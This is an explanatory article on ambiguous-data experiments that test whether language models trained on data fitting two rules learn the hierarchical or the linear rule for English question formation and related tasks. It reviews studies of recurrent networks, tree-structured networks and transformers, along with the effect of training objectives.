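# Ambiguous-data experiments: finding out which rule a language model learns when its training data fit two

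## How an ambiguous-data experiment works

An ambiguous-data experiment is a way to find out which rule a learner has taken from its examples when more than one rule fits them. The experimenter trains the learner on examples that two rules explain equally well, then tests it on examples where the rules give different answers. The reasoning comes from a long argument in linguistics about how children learn grammar. Researchers now apply it to language models, neural networks that learn from text to predict and produce words.

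The standard case is the English yes/no question. A speaker makes one from a statement by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *does*, *can* or *is*) to the front. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give two statements that show where the difficulty lies:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the auxiliary of the main clause |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
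| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the first statement, *does* is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause, so the two rules produce the same question. In the second, the clause *who doesn't sing* stands between the subject and its verb, which linguists call center embedding. The first auxiliary is now *doesn't*, which belongs to the embedded clause, so the two rules produce different questions, and only the one in the right-hand column is grammatical English.

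"Move the first auxiliary" is a linear rule because it refers only to word order. "Move the auxiliary of the main clause" is a hierarchical rule because it refers to phrase structure, the way phrases and clauses nest inside one another. Examples like the first statement make up an ambiguous training set. Examples like the second, which the experimenter keeps back until training is over, make up the disambiguating test set. The hierarchical rule is the intended rule here, the one the experimenter wants the model to learn. Its rival, the linear rule, fits all the training data but gives wrong results on other examples.

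### Why examples never settle the rule

More training examples of the same kind would not help. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many functions, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, point out. Arithmetic makes this easy to see. Suppose a function f gives the right output at the training inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then

g(x) = f(x) + c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − xₙ)

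gives exactly the same outputs at those inputs, whatever number c is, because the product is zero at each of them. Everywhere else g can be as far from f as one likes. Grammar has its own versions. "Move the main auxiliary in sentences of up to thirty words and the first auxiliary in longer ones" is a silly rule, but it fits every set of short sentences that the sensible rule fits.

Examples eliminate some rules. "Move the last auxiliary" works for *My unicorn does move* but fails on the sentence about the waiting dogs, where it would yield *Do my unicorn does move the dogs that wait?* Other rules always remain, though, and which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its preference among rules that fit its training data equally well.

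A neural network's bias can come from several sources. A network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the formula and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. The weights start at random values, and the examples arrive in random order. A single number, called the seed, determines both, so the same seed repeats a run and a new seed gives a different one. Two runs with different seeds can fit the training data equally well and still learn different rules.

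A network can also acquire inductive bias from earlier training. Most language models first go through pretraining, which is general training on large amounts of text, and then fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of one task. Warstadt and colleagues treat the pretrained network as the learner at the fine-tuning stage. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, it searches the possible rules differently than it would from random weights.

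### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky used the question example in 1971 to argue that children come to language with part of its grammar already in place. Pullum and Scholz (2002) trace the name "argument from poverty of the stimulus" to a 1980 text by Chomsky; the stimulus is the speech a child hears. As Lasnik and Lidz (2016) summarize the argument, experience falls far short of determining what speakers know, so biology must supply much of the rest. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) break the argument into steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. Applied to questions, the steps are as follows.

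1. A child has to find the correct rule for forming questions among a set of candidate rules.
2. The speech available to the child is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and it does not eliminate most of the candidates.
3. Children nevertheless arrive reliably at the correct rule.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could tell that rule from the others, given such input.
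5. Therefore children must have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

Step 2 is a claim about how often children hear direct positive evidence, meaning sentences that fit the hierarchical rule and contradict the linear one, such as *Is the man who is tall in the other room?* Yang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children are of this kind, and give their own figure of 0.22%. Chomsky held that a child might never hear one.

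The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is also the easiest step to attack. A general learning procedure might be able to reach the hierarchical rule even if nobody can see how. A learner with no built-in grammar that reached this rule from ambiguous data would be a counterexample, which is one reason linguists took an interest in neural networks. The dispute over innate grammar is still open.

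Step 3 requires testing children. In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) had thirty children aged three to five ask questions to a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character. One experimenter operated the doll while the other gave prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." Each child got six of these prompts, all with a relative clause inside the subject, where the linear rule produces the wrong question.

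Of 168 responses, 101 were grammatical. The younger half of the children gave 31 grammatical responses out of 81, and the older half 70 out of 87. From these results and a second experiment on the children's errors, Crain and Nakayama concluded that children "unerringly" choose structure-dependent rules. The 40% error rate does not by itself contradict this, because only one kind of error is a sign of the linear rule, the kind in *Is the dog that sleeping is on the blue bench?* A child who loses track halfway through a long question also makes an error, but not one that is evidence for the linear rule. The same distinction between errors matters when the learner is a network.

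The study could not exclude every alternative, since a disambiguating test may not separate rules that its designer didn't think of. Crain and Nakayama mention a suggestion from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children might avoid moving a verb out of any clause whose content the listener already takes for granted. Relative clauses often have such content, and this rule gives the same answers as the hierarchical one on every sentence in the study.

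### From an argument to a method

Nobody knows exactly what the children in such a study have heard at home. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, avoided this problem by teaching adults something new and withholding the cases that would decide between the rules. Wilson called this the "poverty of the stimulus method" and argued that, while linguists might disagree about how impoverished a child's input is, they could not dispute how impoverished the input was in the experiment. Wilson acknowledged that the adults still brought other knowledge to the laboratory.

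The task was a language game with made-up words, in which the *k* of *keep* turned into the *ch* of *cheap*, and the *g* of *gear* into the *j* of *jeer*. Twenty-two students played, in two equal groups. One group heard the change before the vowel of *keep* and no words with *k* or *g* before the vowel of *cape*. The other group heard the change before the vowel of *cape* and nothing with the vowel of *keep*. Exposure lasted about four minutes. After a short break spent doing arithmetic, everyone responded to the same eighty words, which included both vowels.

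Students who had learned the change before the *cape* vowel applied it about as often before the *keep* vowel, which was new to them. They changed *g* in 49% of words with the practised vowel and 48% of words with the new one, and *k* in 19% and 20%. Students who had learned it before the *keep* vowel mostly did not extend it to the *cape* vowel. They changed *g* in 52% of words with the practised vowel but 14% of words with the new one, and *k* in 44% and 13%. Both groups had the same amount of evidence, and each lacked examples of the vowel the other had practised, so an unbiased learner should have generalized equally in both directions. The difference matches a pattern across languages, in which those that make this change before the *cape* vowel generally also make it before the *keep* vowel, but not the reverse. Wilson attributes it to a bias toward changes between similar-sounding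 consonants.

Warstadt and colleagues cite Wilson for the design they used on pretrained language models. Meanwhile, other researchers had tested neural networks directly on forming questions. In 2007 Robert Frank and Donald Mathis trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions, but the networks' choices depended heavily on which auxiliaries a statement contained. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tried the task on newer recurrent networks and found that one of six designs consistently preferred the hierarchical rule. Researchers have since used the method without addressing the argument about children. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), for example, state in a footnote to *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* that they borrow the experimental setting and claim nothing about the original debate.

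### The design in order

The experimenter first chooses two rules. Both must be simple enough for the model to learn, and they must give different answers on inputs that the experimenter can produce in large numbers. In one task that Warstadt and colleagues built, the model gives each sentence a yes-or-no label. It could get every training label right by checking either whether the main verb is in its *-ing* form or whether *the* comes before *a*.

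Experimenters make a training set ambiguous mostly by leaving out examples that fit only one of the two rules. McCoy and colleagues removed every question whose subject contained a relative clause. If they had also removed the matching statements, a network could have learned that subjects never contain relative clauses, and its test answers would have been weak evidence of which rule it had learned. They therefore added a second task, repeating a statement unchanged, and kept those statements there. Experimenters have less control with a pretrained model, because the pretraining text may contain many sentences that favor one rule even if the fine-tuning examples fit both.

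Next, the experimenter runs control experiments, training the model on unambiguous data for one rule at a time to check that it can learn each of them. A model that cannot tell the main verb from other verbs will rely on the order of *the* and *a* because it has no alternative, and this inability would look like a preference on the disambiguating test.

The network then goes through its main training run on the ambiguous set. McCoy and colleagues held out two groups of 10,000 sentences to test the trained network. The first contained new sentences of the kinds used in training. Both rules give the correct answers on these, so a high score shows only that the network has learned the task, and a low score means that it may not have learned a rule yet. The second contained the kind of question withheld from training, on which the two rules give different answers.

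For these disambiguating items, McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because a network may move the right auxiliary and then drop or repeat a word later on. They used only statements whose two auxiliaries differ, so that the two rules give different first words. Given *my yak who the seal can amuse will giggle*, the hierarchical rule puts *will* first and the linear rule puts *can* first. Most of Crain and Nakayama's sentences contained *is* twice, so both rules would have given the same first word.

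A model that has only learned to predict running text may never have practised turning statements into questions. For such models experimenters often compare two finished sentences that differ in one respect, such as *Dogs on the donkey play the cello* and *Dogs on the donkey plays the cello*. Yamaguchi and colleagues count a pair as correct when the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a sentence's words:

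accuracy = (pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity) / (all pairs)

The experimenter repeats the procedure with new random seeds. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of six designs and two small artificial versions of English, 1,200 in all. Qin and colleagues used 50 seeds for each training set.

When models learn the rival rule, a further stage called inoculation can be useful. It mixes a small share of disambiguating examples into the otherwise ambiguous training set. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples and trained again. If two models both learn the rival rule from fully ambiguous data, the one that needs fewer disambiguating examples to learn the intended rule instead has the stronger leaning toward it. In their experiments, models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples.

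### Reading the score

Generalization accuracy is the share of disambiguating test items that the model answers according to the intended rule. When each item has two possible answers, one for each rule, a model that always follows the intended rule scores 100% and one that always follows the rival rule scores 0%. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% does not mean that the model failed to learn.

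This reading fails when the model can give an answer that neither rule predicts. For example, the simplest recurrent networks that McCoy and colleagues tested often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. A low score then does not show that the model learned the linear rule, so the experimenter has to count the linear answers separately.

Scores around 50% are the hardest to interpret. The model may be guessing, applying one rule to some items and the other rule to the rest, or consistently following a third rule. One such rule is "move the first auxiliary, unless it comes directly after *who* or *that*; in that case move the next one". It fits the ambiguous training set perfectly, because in those questions the first auxiliary always belongs to the main clause. On *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, the rule skips *doesn't* and gives the correct question.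 On *my yak who the seal can amuse will giggle*, the first auxiliary follows *seal*, so the rule moves *can* and gives the linear answer. A model that always followed this rule would score exactly 50% on a test with equal numbers of both sentence types. Scoring the types separately would reveal the pattern, with 100% on the first type and 0% on the second.

Even a perfect score doesn't show which rule a model learned unless the training set rules out the other rules that would earn the same score. "Move the last auxiliary" also forms the right question from the sentence about the singing unicorn, and only training sentences like the one about the waiting dogs rule it out. Crain and Nakayama had the same concern about children, so they added a control sentence with the relative clause at the end, *The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking*. The children turned it into a grammatical question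 in 26 of 28 responses, which counts against a last-auxiliary rule.

An average over seeds can also hide a split between runs. If fifty runs average 50%, all fifty might be near 50%, or twenty-five might have reached 100% and twenty-five 0%. In the second case, every model has learned a definite rule, and chance during training determined which one. Qin and colleagues found something close to this second case. The runs that settled down clustered near the two extremes, while others were still swinging between them when training ended. An experiment with only a few seeds can easily miss such a split. If half of all runs end with each rule, three runs will all agree one time in four (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly report a firm preference for one rule.

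## Question formation in encoder-decoder networks trained from scratch

Much of the later work on English questions uses sentences that McCoy and colleagues generated for studies in 2018 and 2020. They trained their networks from random weights, so any preference for one rule had to come from the network's design, the training procedure or the examples. The only design that preferred the hierarchical rule in 2018 followed the linear rule on a second task in 2020, which counts against that design having a general preference for hierarchical rules.

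### A small artificial English

A program generated the sentences for the 2018 study from a grammar with 66 words. The nouns were the names of twelve animals and the word *xylophone*, in singular and plural. A noun could have one modifier, either a prepositional phrase such as *by the zebra* or a relative clause such as *who will sleep*. A modifier could not contain another. Every verb had an auxiliary, so that there was always one to move when forming a question. Each input ended with a marker for whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question.

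| Relative clause | Example statement | Copied in training | Made into a question in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the newt can confuse my yak by the zebra | yes | yes |
| On the object | the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep | yes | yes |
| On the subject | the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak | yes | no |

The training set had 120,000 sentences and lacked only the questions in the bottom row, where the two rules disagree. In later experiments, the copied statements in that row influenced which rule a network learned.

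One version of the grammar used the auxiliaries *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which go with any noun. The other used *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, which must agree with the subject. In *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks*, the second auxiliary is *do* because *walruses* is plural, even though the singular *newt* is closer. Such sentences don't show how to form a question, but they are evidence that the language has phrase structure. All six designs moved the main auxiliary significantly more often after training on the version with agreement. McCoy and colleagues tested the networks only on sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the subject, so that networks couldn't find the right auxiliary by agreement alone.

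### Six recurrent designs

In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder reads the statement one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each word. The decoder starts from the final hidden state and produces the output one word at a time.

McCoy and colleagues used three types of recurrent network, which differ in the formula that updates the hidden state. The simple recurrent network uses the oldest formula. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM) add "gates", numbers that control how much old information the network keeps. The researchers trained each type with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use the encoder's hidden states after every word instead of only after the last.

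Every design except the simple network without attention got over 94% of the ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, only the GRU with attention strongly favored the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time, although one LSTM run with attention scored almost perfectly.

These scores count only the first word. The GRU with attention got 3% of the withheld questions entirely right, and its errors cast some doubt on whether it had learned the hierarchical rule. To form a question, the network must put an auxiliary at the front and delete it from its old place. In 21% of its outputs, it put the main auxiliary in front but deleted nothing, as in *could his newt who can giggle could swim*. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study often made this error too. In another 24%, it put the main auxiliary in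 front but deleted the first auxiliary in the sentence, as in *could his newt who giggle could swim*. None of the children made this error, and no hierarchical rule produces it.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner can come to prefer the hierarchical rule without a built-in restriction to hierarchical rules. They left open whether it needs a milder bias toward them.

### A second task

A preference for the main auxiliary could come from something peculiar to questions. To check this, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a task called tense reinflection, in which the network changes a sentence from the past to the present tense. English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out which present-tense form to use. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, two rules give different answers:

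- The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject: *my zebra by the yaks swims*.
- The linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun: *my zebra by the yaks swim*.

The training set contained present-tense answers only for sentences on which these rules agree, such as *my yak swam*. As with questions, training also included a copying task, here with past-tense sentences that included the types on which the rules disagree. The measure was main-verb accuracy, the share of disambiguating test sentences in which the network produced the correct main verb.

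McCoy and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of attention. With location-based attention, which the 2018 study used, the decoder selects input positions without first checking their contents. With content-based attention, it compares its own state with the encoder's state at each word. The researchers trained each design 100 times on each task, with 100,000 examples. The table gives the median scores for these designs and for two others discussed later.

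| Network | Attention | Questions: main auxiliary first | Tense: correct main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | location-based | 43% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent | content-based | 64% | 0% |
| GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | location-based | 78% | 0% |
| GRU | content-based | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM | none | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM | location-based | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM | content-based | 1% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | none | 5% | 5% |
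| Tree-structured GRU | none | 99% | 94% |

The simple network without attention is left out because it failed to learn either task. Two of the other eight ordinary designs, including the successful design from 2018, followed the hierarchical rule more often than the linear rule on questions. All eight almost always followed the linear rule on tense.

The same design could score very differently depending on the random seed. The simple network with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% on questions.

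So did details of the arithmetic that have no obvious connection with grammar. An LSTM has a memory c that it updates after each word:

new c = f · (old c) + i · g

Here f and i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. If f and i are both close to 1, c can grow by almost 1 with every word, so the network can use it to count positions. Counting should make a rule about word order easier to learn. A GRU cannot count this way because its update keeps the values between −1 and 1. McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM with the same limit by dividing f and i by their sum:

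new c = f/(f + i) · (old c) + i/(f + i) · g

With location-based attention, this change raised the LSTM's score on questions from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

### Why the two tasks can disagree

McCoy and colleagues mention familiar word sequences as a possible cause of the preference for the main auxiliary in two of their designs, but they do not claim to know the cause. A comparison of the two tasks makes this explanation plausible.

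In the tense task, the pair *yaks swim* occurs in training but *yaks swims* never does. The linear answer to *my zebra by the yaks swam* ends in *yaks swim* and contains only familiar pairs of neighboring words. The correct answer ends in the unfamiliar *yaks swims*, so a network that favors familiar pairs will follow the linear rule.

In the question task, the effect of familiar word pairs depends on the relative clause. The linear rule turns *the newts who don't fly do see my yak* into *don't the newts who fly do see my yak?* The pair *who fly* never occurs in training, because every relative clause in the training data keeps its auxiliary. The correct question, *do the newts who don't fly see my yak?*, also has a new pair, *fly see*, so familiarity does not clearly favor either rule. But the linear rule turns *my yak who the raven does amuse doesn't giggle* into *does my yak who the raven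 amuse doesn't giggle?* Every pair in that question is familiar, so familiarity favors the wrong question in this case.

The simple network with content-based attention behaved as this account predicts. It almost always moved the right auxiliary in sentences of the first kind and the wrong one in sentences of the second. The odd rule described earlier, "move the first auxiliary, unless it comes directly after *who* or *that*", would produce the same results. The network had therefore probably learned something other than a weak preference for the hierarchical rule, even though its median of 64% could suggest one.

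A high score on one task could therefore come from a general hierarchical bias or from any habit that gives the same answers on that task. A general bias should show up wherever a hierarchical rule competes with a linear one, whereas a habit based on word pairs may help on one task and hurt on another. Failing the second task is good evidence against a general bias, but passing it is weaker evidence for one, since two tasks are a small sample of grammar.

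### Networks that receive the parse

The tree-structured GRU was the only network in the 2020 study to pass both tasks. It relies on a parse, a description of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. In *my yak does giggle*, *my yak* is one phrase and *does giggle* is another.

An ordinary encoder works through these words from left to right. The tree-structured encoder first combines the numbers for *my* and *yak* into a list of numbers for the phrase *my yak*. It does the same for *does giggle*, then combines the two results, and continues until a single list represents the whole input. The parse, which the experimenters supply, determines what the network combines at each step. The decoder starts with a list for the whole output, splits it into two lists, and keeps splitting the results, producing a word whenever it reaches the end of a branch. It therefore needs a parse of the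 output as well.

This network also got 69% of the withheld questions completely right, while the other designs scored close to zero. McCoy and colleagues then tested several explanations.

In control experiments with unambiguous data, the tree-structured network and the ordinary GRU could each learn either "move the first auxiliary" or "move the main auxiliary", with 100% first-word accuracy. The tree-structured network was therefore not restricted to hierarchical rules, and the difference between the two networks on ambiguous data came from an inductive bias rather than a limit on what they could learn.

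The networks gave hierarchical answers on both tasks only when the correct parse was built into their computation. When McCoy and colleagues instead gave the parse to an ordinary GRU as brackets in the text, as in *[[my yak] [does giggle]]*, its score rose from 1% to 35% on questions but fell from 4% to 0% on tense. A tree-structured network given the wrong trees, which grouped each word with everything to its right regardless of meaning, scored 5% on questions and 7% on tense.

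The question task may have been easier than it looks, because the network's computation followed the correct parse of the output as well as the input, as *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) points out. In the correct question *do the newts who don't fly see my yak?*, the relative clause has three words. Under the linear rule it would have two, because its auxiliary would have moved to the front. The correct tree therefore has a place for *don't* inside the relative clause, which is a hint that another auxiliary belongs in front. Consistent with this, a network with an ordinary encoder and a tree-structured decoder put the main auxiliary first 90% of the time, even though it got none of the ordinary test sentences right. A network with a tree-structured encoder and an ordinary decoder put it first only 13% of the time.

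### Transformers trained the same way

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no recurrent unit and use attention to combine information from different words directly. By 2021, pretrained transformers did well on many tests of grammar, but they had trained on so much text that it was hard to tell whether their design or their data explained the results. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, separated the two by training small encoder-decoder transformers from scratch on the tasks from the 2020 study.

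They trained each design ten times. The transformers learned the training tasks at least as well as the recurrent networks, but their median first-word accuracy on the withheld questions was 0.03%, the lowest of any design, and accuracy barely varied between seeds. The transformers also followed the linear rule on tense reinflection.

Petty and Frank added two more tasks. In one, networks had to negate a sentence by inserting *not* before the main verb. The training set contained no negated sentences that began with an adverbial clause, so the networks could fit it by negating the first verb. Given *because the cat will swim the bird will sing*, they overwhelmingly put *not* in the clause about the cat instead of the main clause. Transformers and recurrent networks did equally badly.

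The other task was to translate sentences into a logical notation, which meant working out whom words like *himself* refer to. In *the boy by the king sees himself*, *himself* refers to the boy. A network that links *himself* to the most recent noun before the verb will answer that the boy sees the king. The transformers and GRUs mostly gave this linear answer, but the LSTM without attention gave the hierarchical one in 65.8% of cases (the median over ten runs). The same design had put the right auxiliary first in only 2% of McCoy and colleagues' questions, so testing it on *himself* alone might have led researchers to conclude that it had a hierarchical bias.

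Petty and Frank concluded that transformers owe their success on grammar tests mainly to massive training sets and not to a bias in their design. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since none of the transformers they tested was pretrained.

### Is built-in structure necessary?

Only the tree-structured network succeeded, so McCoy and colleagues inferred that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the learner's design, "at least when learning from text alone". On their reading, a child would also need some bias toward the correct trees. That bias need not be innate knowledge of the trees, because children might work out phrases from intonation or meaning before they learn to form questions.

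The inference has a gap, because the successful network received correct parses, which nobody gives to a child, instead of discovering structure itself. The ordered-neurons LSTM in the table is a closer comparison because its design encourages it to build its own approximate tree, but it followed the linear rule on both tasks. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) reports similarly weak results from transformers that infer their own phrases. After pretraining, one such model usually grouped *the* with a following adjective before adding the noun. In *the happy dog*, for example, it would group *the happy* first, whereas standard analyses group *happy dog* first. The design only slightly improved the detection of grammatical errors.

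DuSell and Cotterell got better results on questions with a looser kind of structure. They added a stack to a transformer, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Parsing programs use stacks to track unfinished phrases, but this network received no parses and had to learn what to store. Its best-balanced version produced the complete correct question 32% of the time on average, while earlier networks without parses had typically scored 0%. But on a version of the tense task with *do* and *does*, every transformer they tested still tended to follow the linear rule, even those with stacks, so by the standard of the 2020 study, a stack does not provide a general hierarchical bias either.

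Another alternative is that evidence from one part of a language helps with learning another. Children might, for example, learn how to form questions partly from clear evidence of phrase structure elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training a GRU without attention on questions and tense together, with ambiguous data for one task and unambiguous data for the other. Unambiguous tense examples raised its score on questions only from 1% to 9%. Unambiguous questions raised its score on tense from 4% to 17%, and to 99% when the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries.

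McCoy and colleagues think the apparent success in the last result is probably spurious. The question data included copied statements such as *my zebras by the yak do read*, in which the verb agrees with a distant subject. These statements were direct positive evidence for the tense rule, so the network did not have to carry anything over from questions. McCoy and colleagues add that people may have a stronger tendency than these networks to treat different constructions alike, in which case learning several at once could help a child more than it helped the GRU.

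The claim of necessity also depends on how the failed networks were trained. Both the 2020 study and Petty and Frank's trained them only to produce the output sentence from the input. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) later got ordinary GRUs and transformers to form hierarchical questions, without parses, by training them to predict every word of the input as well as the output.

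## The same sentences under a next-word objective

Language modeling, or next-word prediction, means training a network to predict each word of a text from the words before it. Developers pretrain most language models this way, so a bias that came from this training would matter well beyond McCoy and colleagues' small artificial English. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from random weights to predict the next word in McCoy and colleagues' sentences, and many of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. They attribute this mainly to much longer training. Ahuja and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) argue that the next-word objective itself was a cause.

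### Training long after a perfect score

Murty and colleagues trained their transformers on each statement and its question as one continuous text. To test a trained network, they gave it a statement and the marker that signals a question, then generated the continuation by choosing the network's most probable next word at each step. Like McCoy and colleagues, they scored the first word of the question.

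The networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, which are the successive rounds of processing a transformer applies to its input. There were ten runs at each depth, each with a different random seed, and every run lasted 300,000 steps. Each step adjusted the weights after a batch of eight examples, so a run went through the 100,000 training examples 24 times.

Accuracy on ordinary sentences reached its maximum early in training. Researchers often stop training then, as Petty and Frank had done. At that point, networks of the best depth averaged less than 40% on the withheld questions, but by the end of training they averaged nearly 90%. On tense reinflection, the average rose from less than 50% to nearly 80%. With several seeds, accuracy came close to 100%.

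The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was already flat after about 10,000 steps, so the late improvement did not come from a closer fit to the training examples. Murty and colleagues call the change "structural grokking". Power and colleagues introduced the word "grokking" in 2022 for networks that begin to generalize on small algorithmic tasks long after they have fitted their training data.

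Generalization also depended on the network's depth. For each depth, Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose generalization accuracy crossed 80% at some point in training. Most seeds did so at intermediate depths, but few or none did among the shallowest and deepest networks. This count is generous because it includes runs that later fall back below 80%. All depths reached similar training losses, so the unsuccessful networks had learned their training examples about as well. Murty and colleagues attribute Petty and Frank's near-zero scores to using transformers of only one to three layers and stopping training early.

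Murty and colleagues also looked for phrase structure inside the networks. If a transformer works phrase by phrase, its internal numbers for *my yak* should depend little on the words around that phrase. The researchers measured this dependence by comparing the numbers for a phrase inside its sentence with those for the phrase alone. They then searched for the tree whose phrases depended least on their surroundings:

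tree score = (average dependence over possible trees) − (dependence for the best tree)

The score rose during training at every depth and ended highest at the depth that generalized best. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention on a few words also grew, but neither distinguished that depth from the others. The best trees came close to the correct parses in all the networks, including those that moved the wrong auxiliary. A network can therefore contain something like the correct phrase structure and still form questions by another rule.

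### Which words count toward the loss

Murty and colleagues' transformers also differed from Petty and Frank's in their training objective, a difference neither paper discusses. Petty and Frank trained theirs to produce the question from the statement, so the network was never penalized for failing to predict the statement itself. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered.

They illustrate it with *my walrus does move the dogs that do wait* and its question. The network receives the text as 21 tokens, the units it reads and predicts. Tokens 1 to 10 are the statement and its full stop, token 11 is the marker that asks for a question, and tokens 12 to 21 are the question and its question mark. For next-word prediction, the loss is

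loss = −log p(s₁) − log p(s₂ | s₁) − … − log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)

Each term is the penalty for one token. A token that the network gave a probability of ½ adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. Ahuja and colleagues compared this objective with four others:

| Objective | What the network has to predict in the example |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | all 21 tokens, each from those before it |
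| Sequence-to-sequence | tokens 12 to 21, with an encoder for the statement and a decoder for the question |
| Prefix language modeling | tokens 12 to 21, with one network for both |
| Classification | a single label, showing which of *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't* comes first in the question |
| Cloze completion | the missing words in *__ my walrus __ move the dogs that __ wait?*, which are *does*, nothing and *do* |

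The most informative comparison is between next-word prediction and prefix language modeling. In the main version of the experiment, both use the same kind of network and let each token draw only on earlier ones. They differ only in whether the loss includes the eleven input tokens.

Those eleven tokens could matter because of subject-verb agreement. In the earlier example, *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks*, a network predicts the second auxiliary better if it links *do* to *walruses* instead of the nearer *newt*. If the network only has to produce the output, it can copy *do* from the statement. Next-word prediction therefore rewards learning phrase structure from the statements, even though the question pairs remain ambiguous.

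### Five objectives on five tasks

Ahuja and colleagues used question formation in English and German, tense reinflection, and two other tasks. One was turning active sentences into passive ones, where the intended rule moves the object to the front and the rival rule moves the second noun. In the other, which they call simple agreement, the network reads present-tense sentences and has to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. For example, after *my zebra by the yaks*, *swims* should be more probable than *swim*.

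The researchers did not use sequence-to-sequence training for simple agreement, because its 50,000 training sentences had no input-output pairs. Each of the other tasks had 100,000 examples, half of them copies. Training lasted 200,000 steps for simple agreement and 300,000 for the other tasks. The researchers used five seeds for each combination of task and objective. Most networks had six layers and 18 million weights.

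Nearly all the networks mastered the ordinary test sentences, but only next-word prediction gave high generalization accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and close to 100% on the other three. On every task, at least one seed reached 100%.

Models trained on the other objectives did worse on English questions than models trained on next-word prediction, even though they trained for just as long. None of them matched it when the number of layers, attention heads or internal dimensions was changed. Early stopping and unsuitable depth therefore cannot fully explain why earlier transformers followed the linear rule.

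The same contrast appeared in a recurrent network, so it is not specific to transformers. Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs on English questions and found that the networks generalized hierarchically with next-word prediction but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

Prefix language modeling is a partial exception. Networks with twelve layers averaged 60% on English questions, and three of the five seeds scored 100%. On German questions and passives, prefix language modeling matched next-word prediction in some settings. So predicting the input tokens is not necessary, although it made success more reliable. The prefix networks still learned to produce sentences word by word, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be enough.

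Sequence-to-sequence networks also scored well on tense reinflection, but perhaps without using phrase structure. In McCoy and colleagues' test sentences, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can choose *swims* in *my zebra by the yaks swims* by making the main verb agree with the first noun. Two further measurements support this suspicion. The sequence-to-sequence networks' tree scores stayed low throughout training, while the next-word networks' scores kept rising. A simple classifier could also recover each word's grammatical category from the next-word network's internal numbers 99% of the time, compared with 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network.

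Always agreeing with the first noun could also inflate the scores on simple agreement, so Ahuja and colleagues ran a stricter test of it that required every verb in a sentence to be correct. This shortcut scores 33% on the stricter test. The transformers trained on next-word prediction did substantially better, so they were not relying on the shortcut alone.

When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copied statements from the training data, the generalization accuracy of models trained on next-word prediction dropped sharply on English questions. The remaining data contained no relative clauses on subjects. Removing the copies made little difference on tense reinflection, where the test sentences have the same overall structure as the training sentences.

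### What the scores leave out

Ahuja and colleagues' average was 75%, but scores varied widely between seeds, with some at 100% and others much lower. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same task and objective with 80 seeds per configuration, and likewise treats the scores as a distribution with two peaks.

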